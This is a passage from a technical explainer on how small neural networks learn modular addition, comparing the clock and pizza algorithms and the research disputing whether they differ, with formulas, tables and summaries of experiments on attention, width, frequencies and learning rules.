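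Zhong and colleagues also found a more specific remedy, which they call an accompanying pizza. It is a second circle with twice the frequency, so numbers that are opposite on the first circle land on the same spot on the second. The accompanying pizza takes the midpoint on this new circle and scores an answer c by

A = −(cos wc, sin wc) · midpoint = −cos w(a − b) cos w(a + b − c),

where w is still the value for the original circle. For 1 and 7, the two numbers are 180° apart on the original circle, so −cos w(a − b) is 1. The correct answer, 8, gets a logit of 1, while answer 2 gets −1.

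This formula needs no ReLU, because it is a contribution from a plus a contribution from b. As explained earlier, a sum of this kind cannot solve the whole task. The accompanying pizza gives the wrong result when the inputs are close together. For 1 + 1, it assigns a logit of −1 to the correct answer, 2. It is useful only alongside the main pizza, which is strongest in those cases. The table shows the correct answer's logit for four pairs on the clock face, using an illustrative weight of 0.42 for the accompanying pizza.

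| Pair | Main pizza | Accompanying pizza | Main + 0.42 × accompanying |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | −1 | 0.58 |
| (1, 3) | 0.87 | −0.5 | 0.66 |
| (10, 6) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| (1, 7) | 0 | 1 | 0.42 |

The combined logit is positive for every pair and varies much less than the main pizza's logit. It therefore behaves more like the clock's logit, which is 1 for all four pairs.

### Two trained networks

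Zhong and colleagues compare two fully accurate transformers, Model A with constant attention and Model B with ordinary attention. They conclude that Model A uses the pizza algorithm and Model B the clock algorithm, although a sentence at the start of the paper's fourth section swaps the two by mistake. Both models' embeddings contain almost perfect circles, so to tell the models apart, the researchers looked at how the logits respond to the inputs.

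| Measurement | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with the six largest principal components of the embeddings | 91.4% | 100% |

**Gradient symmetricity** measures how similarly a logit responds to small changes in the two input embeddings. For a pair (a, b) and an answer c, the gradient of the logit with respect to each embedding is the direction of change that raises the logit fastest. Gradient symmetricity is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, averaged over 100 random combinations of a, b and c. It is 1 if the gradients always point the same way and −1 if they always point in opposite directions.

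The pizza algorithm uses only the sum of the two embeddings, so changing either one has the same effect and the measure is 1. In the clock formula, the gradient for a points at the angle w(c − b) and the gradient for b at the angle w(c − a). The cosine of the angle between them is cos w(a − b), which averages to zero over all pairs. Model B's score of 33% is therefore well below the pizza algorithm's score but above the pure clock formula's.

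Model A's high score is strong evidence that it doesn't use the clock algorithm, but only weak evidence that it uses the pizza algorithm. With constant attention, the network first adds the two embeddings, so it would score close to 100% whatever it then computed from the sum. Zhong and colleagues therefore use this measure to rule out the clock algorithm and a second measure to identify the pizza algorithm.

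**Distance irrelevance** measures how little the logit of the correct answer depends on the difference between the two inputs. The researchers grouped all input pairs by this difference and calculated the standard deviation of the correct logit within each group. Distance irrelevance is the average of these standard deviations divided by the standard deviation over all pairs. In a pure pizza algorithm, the correct logit depends only on the difference, so it does not vary within a group and the measure is 0. If the difference has no influence, the logit varies as much within a group as overall, and the measure is close to 1. Typical pizza networks score from 0 to 0.4 and typical clock networks from 0.4 to 1.

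The measure is a ratio, so it does not show how much the correct logit varies. In a pure clock, the correct logit is the same for every pair of inputs, and the ratio is zero divided by zero. Model B's score of 0.85 therefore describes its departures from the clock formula. These departures depend little on the difference between the inputs, as one would expect if the model mainly used the clock algorithm, but the score alone does not show that it does.

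### Isolating the circles

Zhong and colleagues obtained more direct evidence by changing the trained networks' embeddings. They found the embeddings' principal components, the directions in which the vectors vary most, and kept only two at a time, a procedure they call circle isolation. In both models, each pair of components contained one circle.

With only one circle left, Model A answered 32.8% of the questions correctly. Its accuracy dropped to zero for certain differences between the inputs, as the pizza algorithm predicts for numbers nearly opposite each other on the circle. Model B's accuracy did not depend on the difference. Because the pizza formula predicts which questions Model A will get wrong with one circle, this result is better evidence than a resemblance between curves.

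After isolation, Model B's correct logit depended on the sum a + b, which the clock formula does not predict. The researchers suggest that the model's first two steps are almost free of noise, so all pairs with the same sum reach the same point, but that the final scoring is less exact with only one circle.

They also compared Model A's isolated logits with both formulas. On its three main circles, the pizza formula explained 99.2% to 99.3% of the variance in the logits, and the clock formula explained about 75%. The clock formula would fit fairly well even if the network followed the pizza algorithm exactly, so the 75% doesn't measure how much of the network uses the clock algorithm. Sager and colleagues calculated logits directly from the pizza formula and found that the clock formula explained 81% of their variance. This matches the theoretical value for a large modulus, 8/π², or about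 0.81. The evidence for the pizza algorithm is that its formula also explains almost all of the variance that the clock formula leaves unexplained.

Model A also contains three accompanying circles at twice the main frequencies of 17, 3 and 44, which gives 34, 6 and 29 (88 minus 59). When the researchers isolated these circles, the accompanying formula explained 97.2% to 97.7% of the variance in the logits. With all six circles, the network answered every question correctly.

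The accompanying circles contribute little to the finished network's accuracy. They reach only 16.7% by themselves, and the three main pizzas reach 99.7% without them. The paper does not reconcile the 99.7% with the 91.4% it gives for the six largest principal components, which it also describes as three circles. The accompanying circles seem to matter more early in training. In a constant-attention network after 600 epochs, removing one lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%. Zhong and colleagues suspect that these circles develop early to compensate for the weakness of the main pizzas, and that weight decay later makes them less important.

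### How the ReLU layer doubles the angle

The eight-neuron circuit shows that a ReLU layer can double an angle, but trained networks use more neurons and less tidy weights. Zhong and colleagues examined a pizza network with no attention and two ReLU layers. The second ReLU layer was unnecessary, since the network still answered everything correctly when they removed its cut-off. For one circle, the network used 44 hidden units in the first layer. When the researchers fed in points from around the circle at angle t (in radians), the weighted sum of these units' outputs closely followed 8 cos(2t + 2). The network had doubled the angle, apart from a fixed rotation and change of scale. The researchers showed this with a plot but did not explain why the 44 units add up to a cosine.

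Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, supplied an explanation. They studied constant-attention transformers with p = 59 and found that most neurons respond almost entirely to one frequency. Leaving out differences in scale, the output of a neuron with phase φ is

ReLU[cos(w(a − b)/2) cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)],

and its weight to answer c is

cos(wc + 2φ).

The output phase is twice the input phase. If the first cosine is positive, the neuron responds most strongly when half the sum has the angle −φ, and it most boosts answers near the angle −2φ. If the first cosine is negative, the strongest response comes half a turn away, but doubling that angle leads to the same answers. Each neuron therefore helps double the angle, but only roughly, because it responds across half the circle.

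The errors cancel when the network adds up neurons with many different phases. With infinitely many neurons spread evenly over all phases, the sum becomes an integral, and its value is exactly a cosine:

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos w(a + b − c),

where φ runs over one full turn. Multiplying by the midpoint's distance from the center gives the pizza logit. A real layer has a limited number of neurons, so it approximates the integral in the way that thin rectangles approximate the area under a curve. Each neuron supplies one rectangle, whose height is the neuron's contribution and whose width is its strength in the network. The eight-neuron circuit fits this description as well. It is the same sum with only eight phases, 45° apart.

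Yip and colleagues measured the difference between the sum over neurons and the exact integral in their main network, which used frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22. Using the absolute-value part of ReLU, they found an error of 3% to 5% of the integral's average size. They also derived an upper limit on the error, between 48% and 70%, from the weights alone. This limit is loose, but it holds for all inputs and takes much less computation than testing them one by one. Deriving it requires some understanding of how the layer works, so the researchers treat it as a test of their explanation.

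They repeated the analysis on 151 networks with different random starting weights and training examples. In 100 of them, every neuron had matching input and output frequencies, apart from neurons dominated by a constant. They checked the integral only in these 100 networks, where the errors were below 10% for 82% of the circles. The evidence that the phases are evenly spread is weaker. In the main network, the gaps between neighboring phases averaged 0.054 radians, with a standard deviation of 0.049. Random phases would also give a standard deviation close to the average gap, so the phases cover the whole circle but not at regular intervals.

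The phases may not need to be evenly spaced. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that random phases are enough if the layer is wide enough. In the proof, the two inputs have independent phases and the output phase is their sum, a relation that the forum post *interpreting modular addition in mlps* also proposed. If the inputs share a phase, the output phase is twice that phase, as in the networks of Yip and colleagues. The same doubling appears in the attention-free networks with p = 23 studied by He and colleagues. These networks' 512 neurons also had nearly equal strengths, and the phases at each frequency were nearly balanced around the circle.

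### When a pizza network has clock-like logits

Yip and colleagues also found a result that seems to contradict the pizza account. When they compared the complete logits of their main network with both formulas, the clock formula explained 98% of the variance and the pizza formula explained 86%.

The explanation lies in the two halves of the ReLU function, which can be written as ReLU(x) = |x|/2 + x/2. When the researchers looked only at the contribution of the absolute-value half, the pizza formula explained 99% and the clock formula 85%. The other half is linear, and at a neuron's main frequency it contributes nothing once the phases cancel. But most neurons also respond weakly at twice their main frequency, and there the linear half adds a term proportional to

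−cos w(a − b) cos w(a + b − c).

This is the accompanying-pizza formula. It strengthens the correct answer for nearly opposite inputs and weakens it for nearby ones, so the total logit depends less on the distance between the two inputs. If the accompanying term has the weight of 0.42 from the table above, the clock formula explains about 99% of the variance in the combined logits and the pizza formula about 82%, close to what Yip and colleagues measured.

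Yip and colleagues' result is compatible with the 99% fit to the pizza formula in Model A, because Zhong and colleagues measured that fit after isolating one circle at a time, which removes the accompanying circle. The importance of the accompanying term may also depend on training. Zhong and colleagues set weight decay to 2, while Yip and colleagues set it to 0.01, which would prune an accompanying circle less.

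A network can therefore have low distance irrelevance even when its logits nearly match a clock's. The accompanying term makes the correct logit vary less, but the remaining variation still depends on the difference between the inputs, and distance irrelevance measures only that dependence. Both measures separate Model A from Model B, but a network's score does not show on its own which computation produced its logits. *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* argues that the two kinds of network implement the same algorithm.

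## What selects the solution: width, attention, depth and learning rule

Model A and Model B differ only in whether attention is constant or learned. Zhong and colleagues trained networks at many points between these two extremes to find where the learned algorithm changes from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm.

### Attention rate and width

In an ordinary attention head, a matrix M holds the mixing proportions that the head computes from its inputs. The researchers replaced it with

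M′ = αM + (1 − α)J,

where J is a matrix of ones and α is the attention rate, a number from 0 to 1. At α = 1 the head works as usual. At α = 0 it simply adds up transformed copies of the two inputs. In between, suppose the head would normally give an input the proportion m. It now gives that input a weight of 1 − α + αm, which can only vary between 1 − α and 1. At α = 0.25 the weight stays above 0.75, so the products that the clock algorithm needs make up only a small part of the head's output.

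Almost every attention rate allows both algorithms. At any rate above 0, a head can form some products. Even at a rate of 1, a head can learn to give both inputs the same weight every time, which amounts to adding them. So the attention rate mostly affects which solution training finds, not which solutions the network can represent.

In the first experiment, the networks had a width of 128 and random attention rates. In the second, the width also varied, from 32 to 512. A network of width d has embeddings of length d, four attention heads with d/4 dimensions each, and 4d neurons in its ReLU layer. The main plots include only runs that reached 100% held-out accuracy with circular embeddings. For each run, the researchers measured gradient symmetricity (how similar a logit's sensitivities to the two inputs are) and distance irrelevance (how little the correct logit depends on the difference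 between the inputs).

The networks were pizzas by these measures at low attention rates and clocks at high rates. When the width varied too, the boundary between the two groups was almost a straight line, and wider networks needed a higher attention rate to become clocks. The researchers fitted the boundary with two logistic regressions, one for gradient symmetricity above 98% and one for distance irrelevance below 0.6. Ordinary logistic regression always produces a straight boundary, so the evidence for the shape is how cleanly that boundary separates the runs.

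Zhong and colleagues explain the boundary by the relative strength of attention and the linear layers, which take weighted sums. A higher attention rate strengthens attention, which can multiply inputs together. Extra width strengthens the linear layers more than attention, because their outputs become longer vectors while each attention proportion remains a single number. A wider network therefore needs a higher attention rate before attention dominates.

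This explanation fits the plots, but width changes the embeddings, the heads and the ReLU layer all at once, so the boundary could depend on any of them. Extending the line beyond the tested range correctly predicted that a network with ordinary attention could learn the pizza algorithm at a width of 1,024. The researchers found one (gradient symmetricity 0.995, distance irrelevance 0.156), but they needed several tries, so at that width the outcome also depended on the random start or the training sample.

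The boundary isn't completely sharp. The researchers suggest that networks near it may be hybrids, using some principal components of their embeddings for the clock algorithm and others for the pizza algorithm. The balance can also change during training. In one run with ordinary attention, a pizza-like logit pattern appeared early and then gradually faded.

The boundary persisted through three changes to the setup: a smoother activation function in place of ReLU, separate embedding tables for the first and second inputs, and an equals sign as a third token. McCracken and colleagues agree that these settings change the circuits but dispute that they change the algorithm.

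### Adding or joining the embeddings

Some results for networks without attention are harder to explain by attention strength. Zhong and colleagues also trained attention-free networks that concatenate the two embeddings instead of adding them. These networks had very high distance irrelevance and were less likely to have circular embeddings. They cannot use attention to multiply, yet by this measure they look more like clocks than pizzas. When the researchers isolated the circles of one such network, its logits resembled the clock pattern but did not quite match it.

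Joining lets each neuron weight the two inputs separately. Adding networks with separate embedding tables can do this too, but they behaved much like ordinary adding networks. With 59 tokens and embeddings of length 256, the joining network and the adding network with separate tables can produce exactly the same inputs to their neurons, so the difference between them must come from training. Weight decay may be the reason, since the same function can require different weights in the two designs, but the experiments did not test this.

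Adding a second ReLU layer had the opposite effect, making networks that added their embeddings more pizza-like, with lower distance irrelevance and more circular embeddings. This fits the idea that stronger linear layers favor the pizza algorithm.

### Networks without circular embeddings

The boundary describes only the 34.31% of one-layer transformers that had circular embeddings. Zhong and colleagues also trained transformers with two, three and four layers, of which 9.95%, 11.55% and 6.08% respectively had circular embeddings. Non-circular embeddings also appeared at low attention rates. The pattern was noisier when the researchers plotted all the one-layer runs, including the non-circular ones.

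The test for whether a network was circular used the first four principal components of its embeddings. For each component, it measured the largest share of variation that a single frequency accounts for. A network counted as circular if the four shares averaged at least 99.5%. This is strict enough that a network fails if three components are perfect waves and the fourth has slightly more than 2% of its variation at other frequencies.

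The test can also reject a network that does have circles. If an embedding contains two perfect circles of equal size but different frequencies, the embedded numbers vary equally in all four directions. Principal component analysis separates directions by variance, so each component may then mix the two frequencies. The share of networks that use circles could therefore be higher than 34%, though nobody has measured by how much.

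Besides lines, Zhong and colleagues found embeddings that formed three-dimensional Lissajous curves, the looping figures made by plotting waves of different frequencies against each other. They left the algorithms behind these shapes for later work.

McCracken and colleagues say they have solved this problem. In a network with modulus 91, they found the frequency of each principal component. Two components with the same frequency formed a circle when plotted against each other, and two with different frequencies formed a Lissajous curve. On this view, the odd shapes come from plotting parts of different circles together.

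This explains many of the pictures, but not why networks fail the 99.5% test. The test scores each component separately, so a network passes if every component is a pure wave, even if their frequencies differ. The networks that failed must have had at least one component that was not a pure wave. Some of these may be mixtures of circles, but the example from modulus 91 does not show that all of them are.

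McCracken and colleagues found better evidence in the neurons. They fitted waves to the inputs of every neuron in networks with one to four layers, then replaced the real inputs with the fitted values. Accuracy stayed at 100% across a large range of learning rates and weight decays. After the first layer of transformers, they had to include waves in a + b as well as separate waves in a and b. Deeper networks seem to compute with waves too, at least under these training settings, which differed from those of Zhong and colleagues.

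### How many frequencies a network learns

Depth and embeddings also affect how many frequencies a network uses. Some networks have no embedding table and receive each number as a one-hot vector of p entries, with a 1 in the number's position and 0 elsewhere. With one hidden layer, these networks learn about p/2 frequencies, which is all the distinct frequencies there are.

McCracken and colleagues compared networks with 1,024 neurons per layer on moduli from 59 to 66. They found that adding either a second hidden layer or a trainable embedding table reduces the number of frequencies a network uses to a handful. The effect of embeddings explains a discrepancy between earlier studies, since the one-layer transformers that used only three to seven frequencies all had trainable embeddings.

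The researchers also trained networks with embeddings on much larger moduli p, up to 4,999 for networks without attention and 4,013 for transformers. The number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of p. Between p = 59 and p = 4,999, the natural logarithm rises only from 4.1 to 8.5, while p/2 rises from about 29 to about 2,500.

Both regimes make sense in terms of the margin, the gap between the correct logit and the highest wrong one. In a simplified model, each frequency contributes a clock logit of equal strength. For p = 59, the model gives the following values.

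| Frequencies | Correct logit | Highest wrong logit | Margin per frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.994 | 0.006 |
| 3 (17, 3 and 44) | 3 | 1.94 | 0.35 |
| All 29 | 29 | −0.5 | 1.02 |

For a fixed total strength, no combination of circles gives a larger margin, the smallest gap between the correct answer's logit and a wrong answer's, than using all 29 equally. On any one circle, the logits of the 59 answers add up to zero. If the correct answer scores 1, the 58 wrong answers average −1/58, so the average gap is 59/58, or about 1.02. Combining circles doesn't change this average, and the smallest gap can't exceed it. When all 29 circles are used equally, every wrong answer gets the same logit, so the smallest gap equals the average. McCracken and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Morwani, Edelman and colleagues that the solution with all frequencies has the largest possible margin in one-layer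 networks.

A few frequencies are usually enough, however, because a wrong answer rarely scores high on every circle. The probability that it does falls roughly exponentially with the number of random circles, so the number needed to rule out all p − 1 wrong answers grows only with the logarithm of p.

McCracken and colleagues turn this into a formula. If a network has m random frequencies, its margin exceeds δm with a probability of at least ρ when

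m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

With ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.156, the condition becomes m > ln p. For p = 59, five frequencies therefore give at least an even chance of a margin above 0.78.

The formula is better read as an estimate than an exact bound. Its derivation replaces each cosine with a parabola, which is inaccurate for answers far from the correct one. It also assumes random frequencies of equal strength, but the frequencies in real networks aren't independent. In 100,000 runs with modulus 91, networks that used frequency 2 were less likely to use 1 or 4.

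The margin argument shows that both solutions work, but it doesn't explain why adding an embedding table switches a network from one to the other. McCracken and colleagues say they don't know why this happens. If margin alone decided the outcome, one would expect networks with embeddings to keep all the frequencies.

Deeper networks used fewer frequencies than shallow ones but had larger margins and lower loss. The researchers suggest that neurons in the second layer repeat the computation of those in the first, which raises the correct logit without adding frequencies. Wider layers also tended to use fewer frequencies, and the researchers can't fully explain this either.

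### Learning rules and circuit size

A network with 29 circles and one with four may both add up waves that peak at the correct answer. They differ in how many times they carry out this kind of computation. Networks can also differ in how many neurons they use for it. Sager and colleagues found that changing the learning rule can greatly change the circuit's size without changing the algorithm.

A learning rule, in their sense, combines a method for assigning a learning signal, or credit, to each neuron with an optimizer that turns these signals into weight changes. Their standard rule used ordinary gradients and Adam, a common optimizer that rescales each weight's update so that its size depends little on the gradient's size. The networks had two hidden layers of 256 ReLU neurons and learned addition modulo 31 from 60% of the pairs.

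To measure the size of a circuit, the researchers took the norm aⱼ of each neuron's outgoing weights and calculated the participation ratio

(Σaⱼ)² / (n Σaⱼ²),

where n is the number of neurons in the layer. The ratio is 1 if all the norms are equal and 1/n if only one neuron has any outgoing weight. Multiplying it by n gives an effective number of neurons. For example, a layer of four neurons with norms 1, 1, 0 and 0 has a ratio of 0.5 and two effective neurons.

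With the standard learning rule, the first hidden layer had about 154 effective neurons, and about 84 neurons were nearly unused. Rescaling the gradients of the neurons' incoming weights so that every neuron in that layer received a signal of the same size, without changing the direction of each gradient, raised the effective number to 254. Held-out accuracy fell from 99.8% to 97.6%, while the training loss changed by at most a few percent.

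Because of this loss, the two networks are not quite equally accurate. But in a layer of 2,048 neurons, both kinds of network scored 99.8%, and their circuits differed even more in size, with 332 effective neurons under the standard rule and 2,046 with equal signals.

Outgoing weights can be misleading, since a ReLU neuron can have small outgoing weights and large incoming ones. Sager and colleagues also removed each neuron in turn and recorded the average change in the correct logit. The participation ratio of these effects rose from 0.42 to 0.80, so the computation itself had spread more evenly across the neurons.

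The cause was the balance between each neuron's gradient and its weight decay. In the standard setup, Adam adds the decay to the gradient before rescaling the update. A neuron with a small gradient still gets a full-sized update, but most of that update shrinks its weights. Adjusting only the decay for each neuron, with the gradients unchanged, raised the participation ratio to 0.993, as equal signals had. Scaling the gradient and the decay together left it at 0.574.

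This also explains why most of the other optimizers tested made little difference. Seven of them, including RMSProp and Muon, gave ratios between 0.47 and 0.61. The exception was Nero, with a ratio of 0.986. It normalizes the gradient separately for each neuron and ran without weight decay.

Under the standard rule, the participation ratio was at least 0.997 at epoch 100, when the networks had already fitted the training data. It had fallen to between 0.59 and 0.67 by the time held-out accuracy reached 95%, between epochs 1,250 and 1,500, and it changed little afterwards. Networks with equal signals also grokked, but they ended with almost every neuron in use, so generalization does not require a small circuit.

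Switching to equal signals spread out the circuit even after the network had grokked. The ratio rose from 0.60 to above 0.95 within 300 epochs, and held-out accuracy stayed above 98%.

### Did the algorithm stay the same?

Several checks support the claim that the algorithm did not change. Sager and colleagues fitted a sum of waves in a + b − c to each network's logits, using only the training pairs. The fitted formula alone gave the correct answer for every held-out pair, for networks trained with either the standard learning rule or the one with equal signals. Adding the pizza formula to the fit explained at most another 0.12% of the variance, and distance irrelevance was between 0.976 and 0.990 for all the learning rules.

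These checks are good evidence that the networks share a wave-based computation and that none of them uses the pizza algorithm, but not that they compute identical logits. The waves explained 57% of the variance in the logits under the standard rule and 42% with equal signals. Much of the rest differed between random starts, which suggests that it was not a second shared algorithm.

The networks also differed in how much they relied on their strongest frequencies. When only the top six were kept, accuracy was 86% under the standard rule and 69% with equal signals, so spreading the work over more neurons also spread it over more frequencies. The networks do the same kind of computation but use the frequencies slightly differently, so whether they share an algorithm depends on the level of detail.

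### Consequences of circuit size

The size of the circuit made a practical difference when the researchers damaged or retrained the networks.

| | Standard rule | Equal signals |
|---|---|---|
| Effective neurons, out of 256 | 154 | 254 |
| Held-out accuracy | 99.8% | 97.6% |
| Deletions needed to bring accuracy below 50%, most harmful neuron first | 23 | 61 |
| Largest share of neurons the network can lose and stay above 90%, smallest outgoing weights first | 62% | 20% |
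| Epochs of retraining to reach 90% on subtraction | 640 | 1,540 |

The distributed circuit was more robust because it depended less on any one neuron. It also lost less performance when the researchers deleted neurons at random. The concentrated circuit was easier to compress because many of its neurons could be removed without reducing performance.

Those spare neurons also helped with learning subtraction. An untrained network took 1,410 epochs to learn it, so training on addition first more than halved the time for the concentrated network but didn't help the distributed one. When Sager and colleagues removed the nearly unused neurons from concentrated networks before retraining, the time rose from 652 to 1,204 epochs. This increase accounts for about two thirds of the difference between the concentrated and distributed networks in that experiment.

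The advantage depends on the new task. Subtraction uses the same frequencies as addition but combines them differently. Multiplication doesn't share that representation, and both kinds of network learned it more slowly than a new network did. For a task that only relabeled the sums, such as a + b + 7, both kinds learned much faster than a new network, and the spare neurons gave no consistent advantage.

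## Whether clock and pizza are two algorithms or one

Zhong and colleagues described the clock and the pizza as qualitatively different algorithms that nearly identical networks learn from the same training data. If they are right, the universality hypothesis fails on a task as small as modular addition. Two papers from one research group dispute that the algorithms are different. In the first, McCracken and colleagues argue that both kinds of network follow one general template and differ only in how they carry it out. The second, *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, makes the stronger claim that the networks also share their intermediate steps, and that the clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, does not arise in practice.

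### Simple neurons

Both papers rest on a model of a single neuron in the ReLU layer. A *simple neuron* has one frequency k, a preferred first number s and a preferred second number t. Before the ReLU cut-off, its value is

cos w(a − s) + cos w(b − t),

where w = 2πk/p as before. Its outgoing weight to an answer c is proportional to cos w(c − s − t), so it raises the logit of s + t the most.

On a clock face with k = 1, a neuron with s = 1 and t = 3 has a value of 2 for the pair (1, 3) and mainly supports the right answer, 4. For the pair (2, 4), its value is still 1.73 and it still mainly supports 4, but the right answer is 6. A single simple neuron therefore adds poorly, but such errors cancel across many neurons with different values of s and t, as in the networks of Yip and colleagues.

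A simple neuron's value is a wave in a plus a wave in b. If attention had already added the angles, as in the pure clock algorithm, the value would be a single wave in a + b, such as cos w(a + b − u) for some fixed u. Fitting waves to a neuron's values over all input pairs shows which form it has.

McCracken and colleagues found that the simple form gave the best fit in the first ReLU layer of every type of network they trained, including transformers with learned attention. When they renumbered the inputs so that each neuron had frequency 1, a neuron from Model A, one from Model B and one from a network without attention looked alike. In narrow layers, some neurons also had a weaker second frequency. They trained 500 networks of each type at each of four widths, from 512 to about 16,000 neurons, and the single-frequency fit improved as the layers grew wider.

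This seems to contradict Nanda and colleagues, who described their network's neurons with second-degree polynomials, which contain products of waves in a and b. The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. A second-degree polynomial can also contain first-degree terms, and McCracken and colleagues fitted the values before the ReLU cut-off, which itself turns a sum of waves into something that includes their products.

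### Approximate cosets

Here, a *coset* is a set of numbers that leave the same remainder after division by some factor of the modulus. With modulus 12 and frequency 4, a wave that peaks at 0 has the value 1 at 0, 3, 6 and 9 and −0.5 at every other number. A ReLU turns the negative values into 0, leaving only the multiples of 3, which are a coset.

The modulus 13 is prime, so it has no such groups. A wave with frequency 4 that peaks at 0 now has the value 0.89 at 3 and 10, 0.57 at 6 and 7, and 0.12 at 4 and 9. It is negative at the other six numbers. The numbers with positive values are neighbors on the circle for frequency 4, in the order 4, 7, 10, 0, 3, 6, 9. McCracken and colleagues call an unbroken run like this an *approximate coset*. The neuron responds similarly to its members, whereas it would respond identically to the members of an exact coset.

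They prove that a simple neuron in the first layer is active only on approximate cosets, and that neurons in later layers are active on combinations of them. The theorem adds little to the assumption that neurons compute waves, because an approximate coset can have any length and the positive part of a wave always forms an unbroken run on that wave's circle. They acknowledge in the appendix that every sinusoidal neuron satisfies the theorem and that the proof is short because the definition is so powerful. The neurons of a pure clock would satisfy it too, since the sums at which cos w(a + b − u) is positive also form a run. Approximate cosets therefore can't show whether two networks compute their answers in the same way, and the evidence for that has to come from the fits.

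### The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

The Chinese Remainder Theorem applies when the modulus is a product of factors that have no common divisor other than 1. The remainders after division by those factors then determine the number. For example, to add 10 and 6 modulo 12, one can add their remainders after division by 3 and by 4. The remainders for 3 add to 1 + 0 = 1. The remainders for 4 add to 2 + 2 = 4, which is 0 modulo 4. The sum is therefore 4, the only number from 0 to 11 with remainders 1 and 0.

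A network could carry out this method with one group of neurons for each factor. Each neuron would switch on only if the answer lay in its coset, and the one answer that belonged to an active coset in every group would get the highest logit. McCracken and colleagues propose that trained networks do something similar, which they call the *approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem*. It uses approximate cosets, so it also works for prime moduli. The network uses a few frequencies, roughly as many as the logarithm of the modulus. At each frequency, its neurons raise the logits of the answers that are close to the right one on that frequency's circle, and these contributions add up across frequencies.

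With modulus 13 and frequency 4 alone, the correct answer scores 1, but the answers three above and three below it each score 0.89. With frequency 1 alone, those two answers each score 0.12. When the scores from both frequencies are added, the correct answer scores 2 and the best wrong answers score 1.01.

McCracken and colleagues expected networks to learn the exact theorem when the modulus allowed it. The networks favored frequencies that divide the modulus, but many learned only one such frequency, alongside others that do not divide it. The researchers found no meaningful difference between the neurons for the two kinds of frequency, which led them to the approximate version of the theorem. In a test of 5,000 networks trained with modulus 66, all the architectures favored frequencies with exact cosets. This supports the comparison with the theorem, but it only concerns which frequencies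 a network learns, not how it combines a and b at each one.

The template excludes many ways to add, such as storing a table of answers or placing the numbers along a line. Some wave-based networks do not quite fit it either. One-layer networks without a trainable embedding use far too many frequencies, and McCracken and colleagues mention rare networks that use a single frequency and have very small margins.

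Clock and pizza both fit the template, because each adds up waves from several circles. They differ in how they get from a and b to a wave that peaks at a + b, which the template does not specify. McCracken and colleagues write that "very different pizza or clock circuits" can compute the features, so their result is compatible with the one it appears to overturn.

### Discs and tori

*On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* addresses the step that the template leaves open by studying all the neurons that share a frequency as a group. For each pair (a, b), the neurons' values before the cut-off are the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. With p = 59, the pairs form a cloud of 3,481 points, and the shape of the cloud shows what information the group receives.

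The shape depends on how each neuron's two preferred numbers are related. The value of a simple neuron can be expanded as

cos ws cos wa + sin ws sin wa + cos wt cos wb + sin wt sin wb.

If s = t for every neuron, this becomes

cos ws (cos wa + cos wb) + sin ws (sin wa + sin wb).

The inputs now appear only in the two brackets, which contain the coordinates of the sum of the two circular embeddings. This sum is twice the midpoint that the pizza algorithm uses. The cloud lies in a plane and fills a disc, however many neurons the group has.

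If s and t vary independently, the neurons depend on cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb separately. The cloud then forms a torus, the surface of a doughnut, with a varying in one direction around it and b in the other. Adding the two cosines together and the two sines together projects the torus onto the flat disc.

The paper proves that simple neurons give a disc when their two phases match perfectly and a torus when the phases are independent. Real networks can fall in between. The expansion above shows how gradual the change is. If the phases scatter evenly around a perfect match, the share of the variance that lies outside the disc is the average of

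sin²(δ/2),

where δ is the angle between a neuron's two phases. This share is 0 for a perfect match and ½ for independent phases.

A pure clock would give neither shape. Its neurons would instead receive a point on a circle at the angle w(a + b). The paper concludes that the clock is theoretically plausible but does not occur naturally. The theorem alone cannot establish this, because it assumes simple neurons, whose values contain no products, and that assumption already rules out the clock. The conclusion therefore depends on whether the neurons in trained networks are simple.

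### Model A and Model B again

The researchers downloaded Zhong and colleagues' two original networks and analyzed one group of first-layer neurons in each, at k = 17 in Model A and k = 21 in Model B. In both, the points formed a disc, and two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variance. A network that adds the two embeddings gave the same result. In a network that joins the embeddings end to end, four directions each accounted for about 25% of the variance, as in a torus. By the formula above, 1% of the variance outside the disc corresponds to phases that typically differ by about 11°, so the phases in Model B's group were closely aligned.

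They also added up the outputs of each group's neurons after the ReLU. In both models, the total was highest for pairs of numbers close together on the circle and fell as the numbers moved apart. Zhong and colleagues had treated this dependence on distance as a sign of the pizza algorithm. These findings are good evidence that Model B, their main example of a clock, does not completely add the angles before its ReLU layer.

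They do not explain why Model B's logits look like a clock's. With only one circle left in the embeddings, Model A did worse on pairs of numbers nearly opposite each other on the circle, while Model B did as well on these pairs as on any others. If Model B's neurons received only the midpoint of the two numbers, such pairs would give them almost no signal.

The later paper's appendix offers a possible explanation. In networks with learned attention, a few first-layer neurons combine the simple form with a second-order term, a wave in a + b. In Model B, this term appears as faint patches of activity for pairs that are far apart. The paper describes attention as a nonlinearity too weak to give every neuron such a term. But even a term that accounted for less than 1% of the variance over all pairs could decide the answer for nearly opposite numbers, whose midpoint is close to the center. Model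 B might also be better than Model A at reading small midpoints. The paper tests neither possibility and does not discuss the experiment with isolated circles.

### Phase alignment in hundreds of networks

To see whether the pattern was general, the researchers trained four types of network. According to the appendix, there were 703 of each type, although the main text seems to mean 703 in total. For every neuron, they recorded the pair (a, b) that activated it most. If a neuron's phases match, this pair has a = b.

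In networks that add the embeddings, all the neurons responded most strongly to such pairs, while in networks that join the embeddings, the pairs that drew the strongest responses were spread widely. Networks with constant or learned attention were similar to the adding networks, with slightly more spread when attention was learned.

This procedure assumes that the neurons are simple, but it would probably still have revealed many clock neurons. A neuron that responds only to a + b has the same value for every pair with a given sum. Small irregularities would determine which pair with that sum had the highest value, and most of those pairs would not have a = b.

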